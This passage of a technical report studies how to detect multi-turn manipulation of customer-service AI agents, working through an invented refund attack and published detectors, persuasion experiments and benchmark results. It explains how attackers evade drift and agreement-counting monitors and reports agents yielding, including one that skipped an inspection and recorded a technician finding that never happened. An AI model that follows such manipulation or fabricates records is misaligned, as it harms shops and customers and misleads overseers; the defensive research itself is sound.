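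If the shop kept the original baseline after the traveller passed that check, the alarm would go off again at every turn until the traveller returned to the coat. Computing a new baseline after each review stops the repeated alarms, but an attacker could then use one harmless change of subject to move the baseline closer to their real aim.

### Three things to compare with

The choice of baseline determines which movements the detector notices and whether the customer can influence it.

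| Baseline | Who determines it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated purpose | The operator | Misses forbidden requests that fall within the agent's job |
| The opening turns | Mostly the customer | An attacker can open close to the real aim |
| Known harmful material | Whoever collects the examples | Confuses harmless text that sounds harmful with the real thing |

The agent's purpose is a good reference for comparing messages when the assistant has a narrow job, and a customer cannot rewrite it. But short messages such as "yes, the blue one" may have little in common with any job description, so a drop from the usual similarity matters more than the similarity itself. The layered framework checks the agent's replies instead. Before deployment, the operator picks a reply that fits the agent's intended role, and the software measures how far each live reply is from it.

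*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik) measures drift from the intent that the user declares at the start. It embeds that intent as e(0), embeds a summary of the conversation's current state at each turn as e(t), and calculates a drift score of 1 − cos(e(0), e(t)). This baseline adapts to each user, which a fixed job description can't do. However, if a customer opens with general questions about how the shop protects accounts, a later request to bypass that protection is only a short distance from the baseline.

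To compare text with known harmful material, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, embedded collections of safe and unsafe text, grouped each collection into up to 300 clusters and kept the cluster centres. For a new text with embedding q, they find the ten nearest centres a in a collection and compute

U(q) = −τ × log(average of exp((q · a − 1)/τ))

where τ is a constant set to 0.05. U is 0 when the text matches the centres exactly and grows as it moves away from them. The final score is U for the unsafe collection minus U for the safe one, so a low score means the text is closer to unsafe material. Li and colleagues did not train the encoder for this purpose, unlike Qiu and Li, who used a similar comparison with cluster centres.

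The method distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones well on two test sets, with a ROC-AUC of 0.96 on toxic chatbot messages and 0.99 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, it scored only 0.63, compared with 0.98 for the guard model WildGuard. Harmful-sounding words put a harmless question close to harmful material. The shop has another problem, because a refund to the wrong account looks far more like an ordinary refund than like anything in a collection of harmful text.

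### Distance, speed and direction

The basic detector measures distance, meaning how far the conversation now is from the baseline. It can also measure how fast the conversation is moving and which way. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of when models start to contradict themselves under pressure, tracks three such quantities. It computes the change from the previous user message to the current one, the gap between the current message and the conversation so far, and the total distance travelled. The first of these is a speed:

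speed(t) = 1 − cos(e(t−1), e(t))

The slow-drifting attacker's similarity to the baseline never falls by more than 0.08 in one turn, while the traveller's falls by 0.34 at turn 4. An alarm that detected only sudden jumps would make the shop's problem worse, because it would catch the traveller and miss the attacker.

Li and colleagues compare a fast average of the conversation with a slow one. Each average keeps a share α of its old value and adds the new turn:

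s(t) = α × s(t−1) + (1 − α) × e(t)

A small α makes the average follow recent turns, and a large α makes it change slowly. After a sudden change of subject, the two averages separate until the slow one catches up. This would stop the repeated alarms about the traveller without anyone resetting a baseline.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 496 conversations, giving each measurement to a simple classifier. The gap between the fast and slow averages had a ROC-AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.684 for a single moving average, 0.656 for the last turn alone and 0.636 for a rolling window of three turns. The 95% interval for the gap (0.647 to 0.810) overlapped the other intervals, so they call it a promising signal and not a decisive advantage. The rolling window did no better than the last turn, which is consistent with the window-size experiments, where extra turns diluted the signal.

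Direction could separate the two shop customers more sensibly, because it matters more whether a conversation is moving towards something forbidden than whether it is moving. If w is an arrow that points from permitted material to forbidden material, the movement in that direction is

m(t) = (e(t) − e(t−1)) · w

This is positive when the latest turn moves towards the forbidden material. *NeuroFilter* applies the idea to a model's internal activity instead of embeddings from a separate encoder. A simple classifier learns a direction that separates prompts seeking private information from legitimate ones. The filter then tracks the cumulative movement along that direction over the conversation, which the paper calls activation velocity. The traveller's questions about a city should score close to zero on this measure. It is difficult to find a w that fits attacks the developer hasn't collected.

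### Three cases for the shop's detector

An attacker can delay the alarm by drifting more slowly. Suppose similarity falls by the same amount at every turn. With W = 3 and the first three turns as the reference, the average at turn t has fallen by t − 3 times that amount. If similarity fell by 0.02 per turn, the detector would reach the 0.15 level at turn 11. At 0.01 per turn, it would take until turn 18. Both alarms would come too late for the refund conversation, which lasted ten turns.

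A moving reference makes slow drift even harder to catch. If the detector compares the last three turns with the three before them, a steady fall of 0.04 per turn always gives a difference of 0.12, so the alarm never goes off, however far the conversation drifts. The fixed reference would trigger it at turn 7. The fast and slow averages have the same weakness, because steady drift keeps them a roughly constant distance apart.

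A harmful request can also stay on topic. At turn ten of the refund conversation, the customer asks the assistant to finish a refund, which is the assistant's job. Policy forbids the request only because of the refund's destination, and changing the destination barely changes the sentence's embedding. Changes in tone can be just as hard to detect. *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which users ask a model to revise its text, shows that each reply stays close in meaning to both the previous reply and the first one even as the tone changes. Comparing replies by meaning would therefore miss an assistant that gradually becomes more apologetic or accommodating.

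In tests by Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, detection depended heavily on the kind of attack. They generated attacks of eight user turns each and paired them with legitimate conversations of the same length and surface topic. They also had a model paraphrase the templates so that detectors could rely less on fixed wording. The table gives the results for a rolling window that measures only drift.

| How the attack works | ROC-AUC |
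|---|---|
| Splits a forbidden request into harmless parts | 1.00 |
| Wears down refusals by reframing the request | 0.92 |
| Hides the request among long, unrelated turns | 0.88 |
| Sets up a fictional role, then asks within it | 0.66 |
| Collects separate details about a person | 0.16 |

The role-playing attacks were hard to detect because they stayed consistent with the role they set up. The legitimate versions of the attacks that collected personal details asked about public historical figures and drifted further than the attacks, so the detector ranked most pairs the wrong way round. The perfect score for split requests may partly reflect the generated text, which came from a limited set of templates even after paraphrasing.

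In an earlier version of the test with only three kinds of attack, the rolling window had an overall ROC-AUC of 0.54, close to guessing. At a threshold that caught 90% of attacks, it also flagged 79% of the legitimate conversations. A model that read the whole transcript separated attacks from legitimate conversations perfectly, so the drift score lost information that was in the text. The result was little better on 750 attacks written by people and 222 real legitimate chats, each with three user messages. A detector that used the highest drift score of any turn had a ROC-AUC of 0.62 on these conversations and flagged 64% of the legitimate chats when it caught 90% of the attacks.

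The third case is an assistant with no fixed purpose. A person might ask a general assistant about a recipe, a tax form and a broken printer in one conversation. No job description can serve as the baseline, and the opening turns are a poor guide to what will follow. The remaining baseline is known harmful material, but comparing against it produces errors on harmless text that sounds dangerous. Test conversations that stay on one subject can easily hide the problem. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* includes a set of 183 legitimate conversations written by a model about cooking, travel and similar subjects. Most have two turns and stay on one subject, and they made the tested detector look better than it was on real traffic. Such data would inflate a drift detector's results even more, because a drift detector flags changes of subject.

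### Learning from the whole path

Developers can train a classifier on the sequence of embeddings instead of choosing a distance or a speed by hand. Albrethsen and colleagues used a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the conversation instead of a window. The classifier takes that summary and the latest turn's embedding as input, so a single blatant request can still raise an alarm. They trained it on about 437,000 conversations, a fifth of them malicious. On their test set it reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best open-weight guard models.

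It isn't clear how much of that comes from tracking the conversation's path. The attacks and the legitimate conversations came from different datasets, with different subjects and styles, and the attacks were usually longer. Length alone can be enough to separate the groups in a badly matched test. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik found that in CoSafe, a large public set of attack conversations, every gradual attack has three user turns and every direct one has one, so a program that only counts turns separates them perfectly.

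Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, found a similar problem in their own data and corrected for it. They generated 7,525 conversations with Crescendo, the attack that escalates gradually, against four models. Each attack could last at most eight turns, and 69.6% succeeded. They embedded every message and treated the conversation as a path through the space of embeddings. Their features included the following:

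- the length of the path, L, which adds up the distances between consecutive messages;
- the displacement, D, which is the straight-line distance from the first message to the last;
- the directness, D/L, which is close to 1 when the conversation heads straight for its end point and close to 0 when it wanders;
- the longest run of messages in which the numbers in the embedding keep falling.

Classifiers using these features predicted attack success with a ROC-AUC of 0.991. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the eighth turn. Removing the number of turns from the features made no difference, because path length carried the same information.

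Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the first six turns of each conversation with at least six. On these 2,926 conversations, the ROC-AUC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.70, with recall of 66% to 69% and precision of 29% to 32%. Since 21.9% of these attacks succeeded, the figures imply that the classifiers also flagged 40% to 46% of the failed attacks. With only the first two turns, the ROC-AUC was still 0.61, while Llama Guard 4 performed at chance.

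Every conversation in the data is an attack, so recall here means the share of successful attacks that the classifier distinguished from failed ones. A shop needs to separate attackers from honest customers, but the study includes no honest customers and so can't provide a false-positive rate for them. The correction for length kept only the successful attacks that lasted six turns, about 640 of roughly 5,240, so the corrected results don't cover quicker successes, which are the most common.

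### Warning before the agent complies

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, compared attacks with legitimate conversations and also measured how early the alarm came. They define the lead as

lead = c − d

where c is the first turn at which the model gives a harmful reply and d is the turn at which the detector raises its alarm. A positive lead means the alarm came first. Three separate classifiers judged each reply, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two of them said so.

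SafeDream reads the hidden state of the model it protects, meaning the numbers the model computes internally while processing the conversation. At each turn, it reduces the hidden state to 69 numbers. Five measure how strongly the state points in directions that earlier research linked to refusal, and the detector learns the rest. A small network turns the 69 numbers into a risk score, and the detector keeps a running total of the scores.

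If the total is high but not high enough for an alarm, SafeDream simulates eight continuations with user messages from past attacks and eight with messages from legitimate conversations, each three turns long. A second network predicts only how the 69 numbers would change, so the model does not have to write any replies. The detector raises an alarm if the attack continuations push the total much higher than the legitimate ones do. This assumes that a conversation is vulnerable if a few more hostile messages would make a large difference.

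The evaluation used three sets of attacks, each with a matching set of legitimate conversations. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the topic of the attack's first message, with a similar number of turns. Conversations were regenerated if any of the three classifiers flagged a turn. The protected model was Qwen2.5 7B throughout.

| Test set | Recall | False-positive rate | Lead, in turns | WildGuard's lead, in turns |
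|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 | −0.53 |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 | −0.89 |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 | −0.68 |

WildGuard's leads are negative partly because it judged the model's replies in this test, so it could not flag anything until a harmful one appeared. TARS, which trains the model itself to refuse, is a fairer comparison. Models trained with it refused 0.31 to 0.55 turns before the unprotected model would have complied, with false-positive rates of 4.2% to 5.9%.

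Much of SafeDream's early warning comes from the simulation. Without it, the lead on XGuard-Train fell from 1.11 to 0.53 turns and recall fell to 75.4%. The comparison with legitimate continuations is as important. When SafeDream used only attack continuations, its false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 25.6%.

The early warning also depends on what counts as a harmful reply. On XGuard-Train, SafeDream's alarm comes 1.54 turns before the first harmful reply if all three classifiers must agree that it is harmful, but 1.53 turns after it if one classifier is enough. Although SafeDream did better than the other methods under each definition, an operator concerned about partial disclosures should not count on a full turn of warning.

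Matching the topics of attacks and legitimate conversations makes a test much harder to pass by accident. If every attack concerned weapons and every legitimate conversation concerned holidays, a detector could score highly by recognising weapons, but it would then flag honest historians and novelists. Yan and colleagues checked for this shortcut by replacing the network that tracks the conversation across turns with one that processes each turn independently, which lowered ROC-AUC from 0.908 to 0.517. Shuffling the order of the turns lowered the full version's ROC-AUC to 0.633, so most of the signal came from how the conversation developed.

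The harmless conversations match the attacks only in their opening topic. An attack can move to any topic after its first message, while the harmless conversations are generated with instructions to stay on one subject. The test therefore includes few people like the shop's traveller, and the false-positive rates of 7% to 8% may not hold for customers who change the subject. The clean, model-written conversations are probably also easier to classify than real traffic. SafeDream needs the model's hidden state, so a shop that rents access to a closed model cannot run it.

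### Does harm lie in one direction?

Detectors that measure movement towards harm assume that a fixed direction can represent harm. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) tested this on the hidden states of three small open-weight models. The study used three automated attacks: Crescendo; ActorAttack, which approaches its aim through a network of fictional people; and X-Teaming, in which several models cooperate to plan the attack and then carry it out.

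For each model, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless goals from the average for harmful ones. They used 100 pairs of goals, each with one harmful and one harmless goal on the same topic. Without the pairs, they explain, the direction could partly encode a topic such as chemistry instead of harmfulness. Subtracting within a pair is meant to cancel the shared topic.

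The directions separated harmful from harmless conversations better as the attacks went on. Removing the history or merging all the messages into one generally made the separation worse. This supports reading earlier turns, but it also suggests that early warning is limited, because the signal was weakest near the start, when an alarm would be most useful.

Different attacks moved the hidden states in different directions, and a direction learned from one attack usually worked best on that attack. The directions for Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most similar, while X-Teaming's were nearly unrelated to the others. A detector that tracks movement in a single direction, learned from the attacks its developer had, could miss a new attack.

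The study also compared the harmfulness direction with a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones, and found them only weakly related. A model's internal state can thus mark a conversation as harmful even when the model complies, so a detector that reads this state may have useful information that the model does not act on.

Husieva and Alvarez did not build a detector, so they report no recall or false-positive rate. Unlike their training data, their test data is not matched by topic. It compares 50 harmful goals with 50 harmless ones, such as the location of the Hollywood Walk of Fame or the reasons Napoleon invaded Russia, so topic may account for some of the separation. Later turns were easier to separate, and the researchers suggest this may be partly because attackers state their aims more openly by then. If that explains most of the increase, a checker that reads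 only the latest message would also improve as the attack progresses, and the path would add less than the results suggest.

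## Detecting repeated agreement-priming

A customer can prepare for a forbidden request without changing the subject. At turns five and six of the shop conversation, the customer is still talking about refunds, but the assistant agrees that refunds should be easy and that money on an awkward card is a poor result. Agreement-priming works because answers like these make a later refusal, here at turn seven, look inconsistent. It often appears alongside four other patterns, and each leaves a different trace.

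| Pattern | Why the agent may give way | What a detector could record |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement-priming | A refusal would contradict what the agent has already accepted | Agreements the customer asked for and got |
| Gradual escalation | Each request goes only slightly further than the last | Requests moving towards something forbidden |
| Trust from unrelated favours | The customer has behaved well on another matter | A finished, legitimate task |
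| Plain insistence | The customer keeps asking | Repeats of a refused request |
| Sycophancy, a model's general tendency to agree with users | The model would have agreed at turn one as well | Agreement that doesn't depend on the history |

Insistence alone can have little effect. In the two-turn tests described in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, most agents that had followed a rule kept following it 80–100% of the time when the user neutrally asked them to double-check. Agents that had broken the rule often corrected themselves. GLM, one of the models tested, did the opposite. A detector that treated every repeated question as pressure would therefore flag some questions that make agents more careful.

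### Small requests and refused large ones

Psychologists call the human version of agreement-priming the foot-in-the-door technique. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments in 1966. In one, they telephoned Californian householders with a few questions about soap, then asked three days later if a team of men could spend two hours listing the products in the house. About 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who received only the large request. The figure was 33% among people who had agreed to answer but were never asked the questions, so doing the small favour seemed to matter more than promising it. Later reviews found a weaker average effect, and many individual experiments found none.

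In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester asks for too much, gets a refusal, then asks for what they wanted all along. Jordan (2026) summarises the human research in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. In the original 1975 experiment, 50.0% of people granted the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of people asked directly. A direct replication in 2021 also found the effect, but pooled analyses put the correlation at only about 0.07 to 0.15.

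The customer in the shop conversation uses both techniques. They get agreement at turns five and six, and at turn nine, after being refused a refund twice, they ask only for a note.

### What happens when models have already complied

The clearest evidence in language models comes from *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In each conversation, the user asked the model either to insult them or to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each combination of request and principle, the researchers ran 1,000 conversations that used the principle and 1,000 matched ones that did not, 28,000 in all. Across all principles, the model complied in 72.0% of the conversations that used a principle and 33.3% of those that did not.

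Prior commitment had the strongest effect. In the insult test, the user asked for a milder insult, got it, and then asked for the harsher one. Compliance rose from 18.8% to 100%. In the drug test, it rose from 0.7% to 100%. The researchers caution that this does not rank the principles, since the results depend on how they worded each one. Still, commitment also had the most reliable effect when they added three more insults and two more drugs.

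A larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Commitment raised it from 47% to 83%, the largest increase of the seven persuasion techniques. The newer models resisted more than GPT-4o mini did, but they were still susceptible despite their reasoning.

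According to Jordan, the researchers in this second study scripted the model's earlier compliance. A history in which the model appeared to have complied was enough, even without a commitment of its own. This fits how these models work, since their only record of past commitments is the text they reread.

These experiments also mix agreement-priming with gradual escalation. The first request was a milder version of the second, so the earlier answer may have served as an example to copy as much as a commitment. The experiments are good evidence that granting one request makes a similar one easier to obtain. They are weaker evidence about turns five and six, where the customer gets the assistant to agree with general statements.

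*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) comes closer to that case. It tests a trading agent that another firm invites to collude. When the agent's transcript contained earlier exchanges in which it had gone along with the other firm, it agreed in words 39% of the time, compared with 15% without them, but its trades did not change. Past agreement may thus lead to more agreement without leading to the forbidden action, and a detector that counts only verbal agreement could raise an alarm about a customer who isn't changing what the agent does.

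Hashemi Rad and colleagues included a foot-in-the-door customer among the comparison attacks for TACT-Bench, a simulated retailer with an explicit policy. The customer worked towards the forbidden outcome through a series of small commitments, six by default. The agents tested failed 25.2% of these attacks on average, a modest increase over the 20.5% they failed when a customer with the same goal had no prescribed tactics. The difference was larger for Mistral-Large-3 (34.6% against 22.9%), while GPT-5.6-SOL failed 22.2% of the time in both cases.

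### When a refusal comes first

Whether a refused large request helps a customer get a smaller one granted depends on the model. Jordan tested nine models on 60 questions that each asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution, such as which one deserved a particular accusation. The large version demanded a full ranking and a declaration that it was objectively correct. Each model answered each question ten times per condition, and a reply counted as compliant only if two other models both classified it that way.

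Opus 5 answered the smaller question 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. Three other Anthropic models also became more compliant. Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less compliant, by 15.5 to 23.0 percentage points. All nine models complied more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing a request on another topic, so the retreat itself increased compliance. For several models, though, having just refused something reduced compliance by more than the retreat increased it.

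The technique did not carry over to requests that models had refused in public benchmarks. Those requests mostly asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model complied with them significantly more often, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often. This makes turn nine a poor signal in itself. Honest customers also settle for less after a refusal, and an agent should usually welcome that.

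### An unrelated favour before the attack

The largest increase in the shop tests came when the customer had received help with an unrelated, legitimate task earlier in the same conversation, but no agreement related to the attack. Hashemi Rad and colleagues call this test TrustPrime.

To build the test, the researchers paired legitimate tasks with attacks and removed pairs in which the two shared a goal or interfered with each other. One model judged whether a single customer could plausibly make both requests, another checked that the first task did not undo something the attack needed, and a person reviewed the results. This left 353 pairs. A model then rewrote each pair as a story about one customer, with matching shop records. The scoring ignored changes that belonged to the first task and excluded conversations in which the agent passed the customer to a human before the attack began.

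The table gives each agent's failure rate, counted as in the earlier tests.

| Agent | Foot-in-the-door customer | Standard attack | Attack after an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.7% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 34.6% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.8% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.5% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
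| Mean | 25.2% | 39.3% | 56.3% |

When the researchers resampled whole scenarios, the average rise of 17 points had a 95% interval of 6.4 to 29.8 points. Longer conversations do not explain the rise. The researchers also tested two of the models with attacks split into shorter messages. For these models, the split attacks averaged 12.1 customer messages, compared with 11.2 in conversations with an unrelated first task and 8.4 in the standard attack. Even so, the agents failed slightly less often against the split attacks than against the standard attack.

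The agents did not fail simply because they lost sight of the policy. The researchers re-sent the complete policy to GPT-5.6-SOL and Gemini 3.5 Flash at the start of the second task. Among conversations scored both with and without this reminder, the failure rate was 51.3% with it and 50.4% without it. With the reminder, GPT-5.6-SOL's rate rose from 49.8% to 56.5%, while Gemini's fell from 50.9% to 46.4%. Nearly nine in ten conversations ended the same way in both conditions.

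Hashemi Rad and colleagues conclude that the first task builds trust that weakens the agent's resistance. The controls make that plausible, but failures rose very unevenly across scenarios. They increased in 13 of the 17 scenarios, and four scenarios account for about three quarters of the total increase with all scenarios weighted equally. The failure rate rose from 7.4% to 90.8% in a scenario about promotional credits and fell slightly in one about returns after the deadline.

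Part of this large jump may come from the rewriting, because the second set of attacks has new stories and records as well as a new first task. Running the rewritten attacks without the first task would separate the two explanations. It is also unclear how much of the increase consists of actual violations, because the published split between forbidden actions and unfinished alternatives covers only the standard attacks.

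A friendly opening does not always make a model more compliant. In Jordan's experiment, first answering one harmless factual question on the same topic made all nine models less likely to give the critical opinion, by 17.8 points on average. In TrustPrime, by contrast, the agent completed a whole task and then faced a customer who kept arguing. A shop can't infer from either result how its own agent will react to a friendly opening.

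### Counting agreements over a rolling window

A detector for agreement-priming needs three marks for each turn:

- a = 1 if the customer asks the agent to agree with a claim or to take a step, and 0 if the customer only asks for information or makes a remark.
- c = 1 if the agent agrees with the claim, takes the step, or concedes part of the customer's case.
- r = 1 if the customer's request refers back to something the agent has already accepted or done.

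The detector runs when a new message arrives, before the agent acts, so it doesn't yet know c for the current turn. Over a rolling window of W turns, the count at turn t is

n(t) = [a(t−W+1) × c(t−W+1) + … + a(t−1) × c(t−1)] + [r(t−W+1) + … + r(t)]

The first bracket counts agreements that the customer asked for and got. The second counts the times the customer has used one of those agreements. The detector raises an alarm when n(t) reaches a threshold. The table applies the detector, with W = 5, to the invented shop conversation.

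| Turn | Customer asks for agreement or a step | Assistant agrees or does it | Customer refers back | Count when the message arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | No | – | No | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| 7 | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 8 | Yes | In part | No | 2 |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| 10 | Yes | Not yet known | Yes | **4** |

Turn eight counts because the assistant refuses the refund but agrees that an exception would be reasonable. At turn ten, the window covers turns six to ten. It contains the agreements at turns six, eight and nine, and the customer now refers back to the account details in the note. A threshold of four therefore raises the alarm just before the forbidden refund. A threshold of three raises it at turn nine, and a threshold of two raises it at turn seven, when the customer asks something that honest customers also ask.

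Some evidence supports marking requests that refer back to earlier tasks or commitments. *AgentPhishing* (2026) tested email agents with 180 fraudulent requests. The agents failed to detect 51 and carried out 21. Both outcomes were more common when a message was written as if it continued an existing task or honoured a commitment. The associations were weak (0.24 for missed detection and 0.14 for compliance, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), and they do not show that this wording caused the failures.

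An attacker who knows about the window can spread the agreements out. If the customer asks three ordinary questions between turns nine and ten, the note is the only earlier agreement left in the window, so the count is only two. A longer window catches more of these cases, but it also gives honest customers more time to build up a score.

Detecting these marks requires interpreting the conversation, so a second model would probably have to assign them. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), GPT-5 mini labelled messages for six principles of persuasion, including commitment, and two people judged 90% of its commitment labels correct. That figure may be too high because the judges saw the model's answer before giving their own. Correct labels of "absent" also counted, so a model could score well on a rare principle by seldom reporting it.

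Errors in the marks affect the choice of threshold. Suppose the model wrongly adds one point to the count in 10% of ordinary turns, independently each time. About 1 in 12 windows of five turns would reach a count of two by chance, and about 1 in 117 would reach three. Real errors would cluster, because a model that misreads how one customer speaks will probably do so again.

### A policy that produces a run of "yes"

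Many honest customers say yes repeatedly because the shop requires it. For instance, the TACT-Bench retail policy requires explicit confirmation before an agent makes certain changes. In this invented conversation, the customer answers each request for confirmation and adds another task.

| Turn | Customer | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks to return some boots | Reads back the details and asks for confirmation |
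| 2 | Says yes, and asks to change who will collect another order | Starts the return, reads back the new name |
| 3 | Says yes, and asks for a delivery note | Changes the name, reads back the note |
| 4 | Says yes, and asks to update a phone number | Adds the note, reads back the number |
| 5 | Says yes, and asks for the same number on another order | |

When the message at turn five arrives, the detector gives this customer the same count as the attacker had at turn ten. The count is four because the assistant has taken three steps at the customer's request and the customer has now referred back to one of them. Counting the word "yes" would be even worse, since the customer says it in four of the five turns and the assistant never endorses a claim.

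One fix is to count only claims, such as the assistant's agreement that an exception would be reasonable. The honest customer's count then drops to one, while the attacker's still reaches three at turns nine and ten, so a threshold of three works in both conversations. But this version ignores actions the agent has already taken. The effects in the persuasion experiments were largest when a model had already granted a similar request, and the claims-only detector might count nothing in those conversations.

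A better remedy is to leave out any step that the agent's own message asked the customer to confirm. The honest customer again scores one. The attacker still scores four at turn ten, because the agent didn't ask the customer to confirm the note at turn nine. If the shop also required confirmation for notes, that step would be left out and the attacker would score three.

Attackers can also exploit the exclusion by wording a new request as an answer to a request for confirmation. In one test conversation described by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, a customer reported damage to a $1,899 sofa. Mistral-Large-3 explained that a technician would inspect the sofa and that the shop would collect it before sending a replacement. The customer said yes and asked the agent to ship the replacement without collecting the old sofa, as though the agent had offered that. The agent did so and recorded a technician's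 finding, although no technician had visited. A detector that excused every answer to a request for confirmation might have excused this reply.

The software can avoid that by comparing the tool call with the exact details the agent read back. If they differ, the customer has not confirmed that call. The comparison would fit naturally into Yu and colleagues' compiled rules, which let each recorded confirmation cover only the next change. The software doesn't need to judge whether the customer is manipulative.

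### Published systems that come close

No published detector appears to count an agent's agreements over a rolling window, so the design above has no recall or false-positive figures. The closest system, *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), trains Llama 3.1 8B to write a short assessment before each reply. The assessment lists which of 11 manipulation cues the model detects in the conversation, including building rapport, escalating gradually, splitting a task, and using the model's earlier outputs to keep pushing. It then gives the best case for an innocent reading and for a hostile one, a risk score from 1 to 5, and a decision to answer fully, answer cautiously or refuse.

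The training discourages the model from reporting cues that aren't there. When at least one cue is present, the reward for the list is

R = (correct − 0.5 × (missed + invented)) / number of cues actually present

with a minimum of −1. As an invented example, suppose a conversation contains gradual escalation and use of earlier outputs, and the model lists gradual escalation and rapport-building. It has one correct cue, one missed and one invented, so R = (1 − 0.5 × 2) / 2 = 0. If a conversation contains no cues, every invented one costs 0.5, again down to −1.

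Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, 14.5% succeeded against TRACE, compared with 31.4% against the strongest competing defence and 74.9% against the undefended model. TRACE also complied with 93.3% of harmless requests on tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. These figures are for the whole system, so a shop can't use them to judge how accurately TRACE recognises any one cue. The attacks also sought harmful content, so a model trained on those conversations would classify a refund to the wrong account as harmless.

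SpecGuard replaces the learned judgement with explicit rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, define 15 facts that software can record about each turn, such as whether the user makes a request to carry something out or whether the assistant gives substantive help. Ten rules then describe forbidden patterns, six of which connect one turn with the next. Their notation can express a simple rule for agreement-priming:

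F(p ∧ X q)

Here F means "at some turn", ∧ means "and", and X means "at the next turn". In an invented example, p stands for "the assistant concedes an exception" and q for "the customer refers back to the concession", so the rule matches any conversation in which q comes one turn after p. In the shop, this rule would miss the attack, because the concession comes at turn eight and the customer refers back at turn ten. SpecGuard avoids this problem for harmful goals by recording whether an earlier goal is still active, and a shop could similarly record whether a concession still stands.

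Each of SpecGuard's rules requires evidence that the assistant helped, so none can match on the user's behaviour alone. Each match identifies the rule and the turns involved, so a reviewer can see why the alarm went off. Detection of agreement-priming would similarly benefit from requiring evidence that the assistant agreed, so that a customer who asks for five agreements and gets none does not reach the threshold.

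An operator can't count on the agent to notice the tactic. In the 2026 study of persuasion, models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. But none of the 5,400 replies in Jordan's door-in-the-face conversations mentioned a persuasion tactic.

### What an unrelated favour leaves to count

TrustPrime's conversations contain almost nothing for an agreement counter to count. In one, the customer asks Mistral-Large-3 to change who will collect an order. The agent asks whether the person is authorised, gets a yes and makes the change. The customer thanks the agent and asks for help with a gift card whose barcode is unreadable. The agent offers to move the balance to a new digital card. The customer accepts but asks for the card to be sent to a new email address, and the agent sends it there.

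The customer never asks the agent to accept a principle and never mentions the earlier favour. If the detector ignores confirmed steps, the change of collector adds nothing to the customer's score. If it counts them, the change adds one point, and the agent's offer to move the balance may add another. An honest customer with two errands would have the same score. Only the new email address, which appears in the tool call, distinguishes this customer from an honest one.

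A check on the call should therefore catch this case, but neither defence that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested solved the wider problem. They tested both on a version of TrustPrime in which the customer gives brisk commands. For Claude Opus 4.8, the failure rate fell from 51.3% to 47.2% with Tool-Guard's fixed rules and to 46.1% with Policy-Guard, the second model that reads the whole conversation. For GPT-5.6-SOL, it fell from 56.9% to 47.6% and 44.7%. Policy-Guard's gains are partly an artefact, because its blocks led agents to pass more customers to a human before the attack started, and the researchers left those conversations out of the failure rate. This happened 19 and 29 times for the two models with Policy-Guard, compared with once and twice without a defence.

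In the reminder experiment, re-sending the policy left the completed first task in the history, where the agent reread it at every turn. A shop could instead start each new errand with an empty history, carrying over only verified facts such as the customer's identity and open orders. This would remove the friendly first task from the agent's input, but the shop would have to decide where one errand ends and the next begins, and customers would sometimes have to repeat themselves.

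## Combining weak signals across turns

A detector that scores each turn produces a list of numbers, which the software must convert into one decision. The any-turn rule uses the highest score, which works when one turn stands out. In the shop conversation, however, a detector might score six turns as slightly suspicious and none as alarming. The software then has to combine the scores, and the most obvious way of doing so fails.

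### Why an average cannot raise the alarm

*Peak + Accumulation*, by J Alex Corll, begins with a weighted average that counts later turns more heavily. If a conversation has n turns, numbered from 0, turn i has the weight

w(i) = 1 + i/(n − 1)

The weights rise from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. The conversation's score is the sum of each turn's score times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights:

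C = Σ w(i) × s(i) / Σ w(i)

Now suppose every turn has the same score s. It comes out of the sum, and the weights cancel:

C = s × Σ w(i) / Σ w(i) = s

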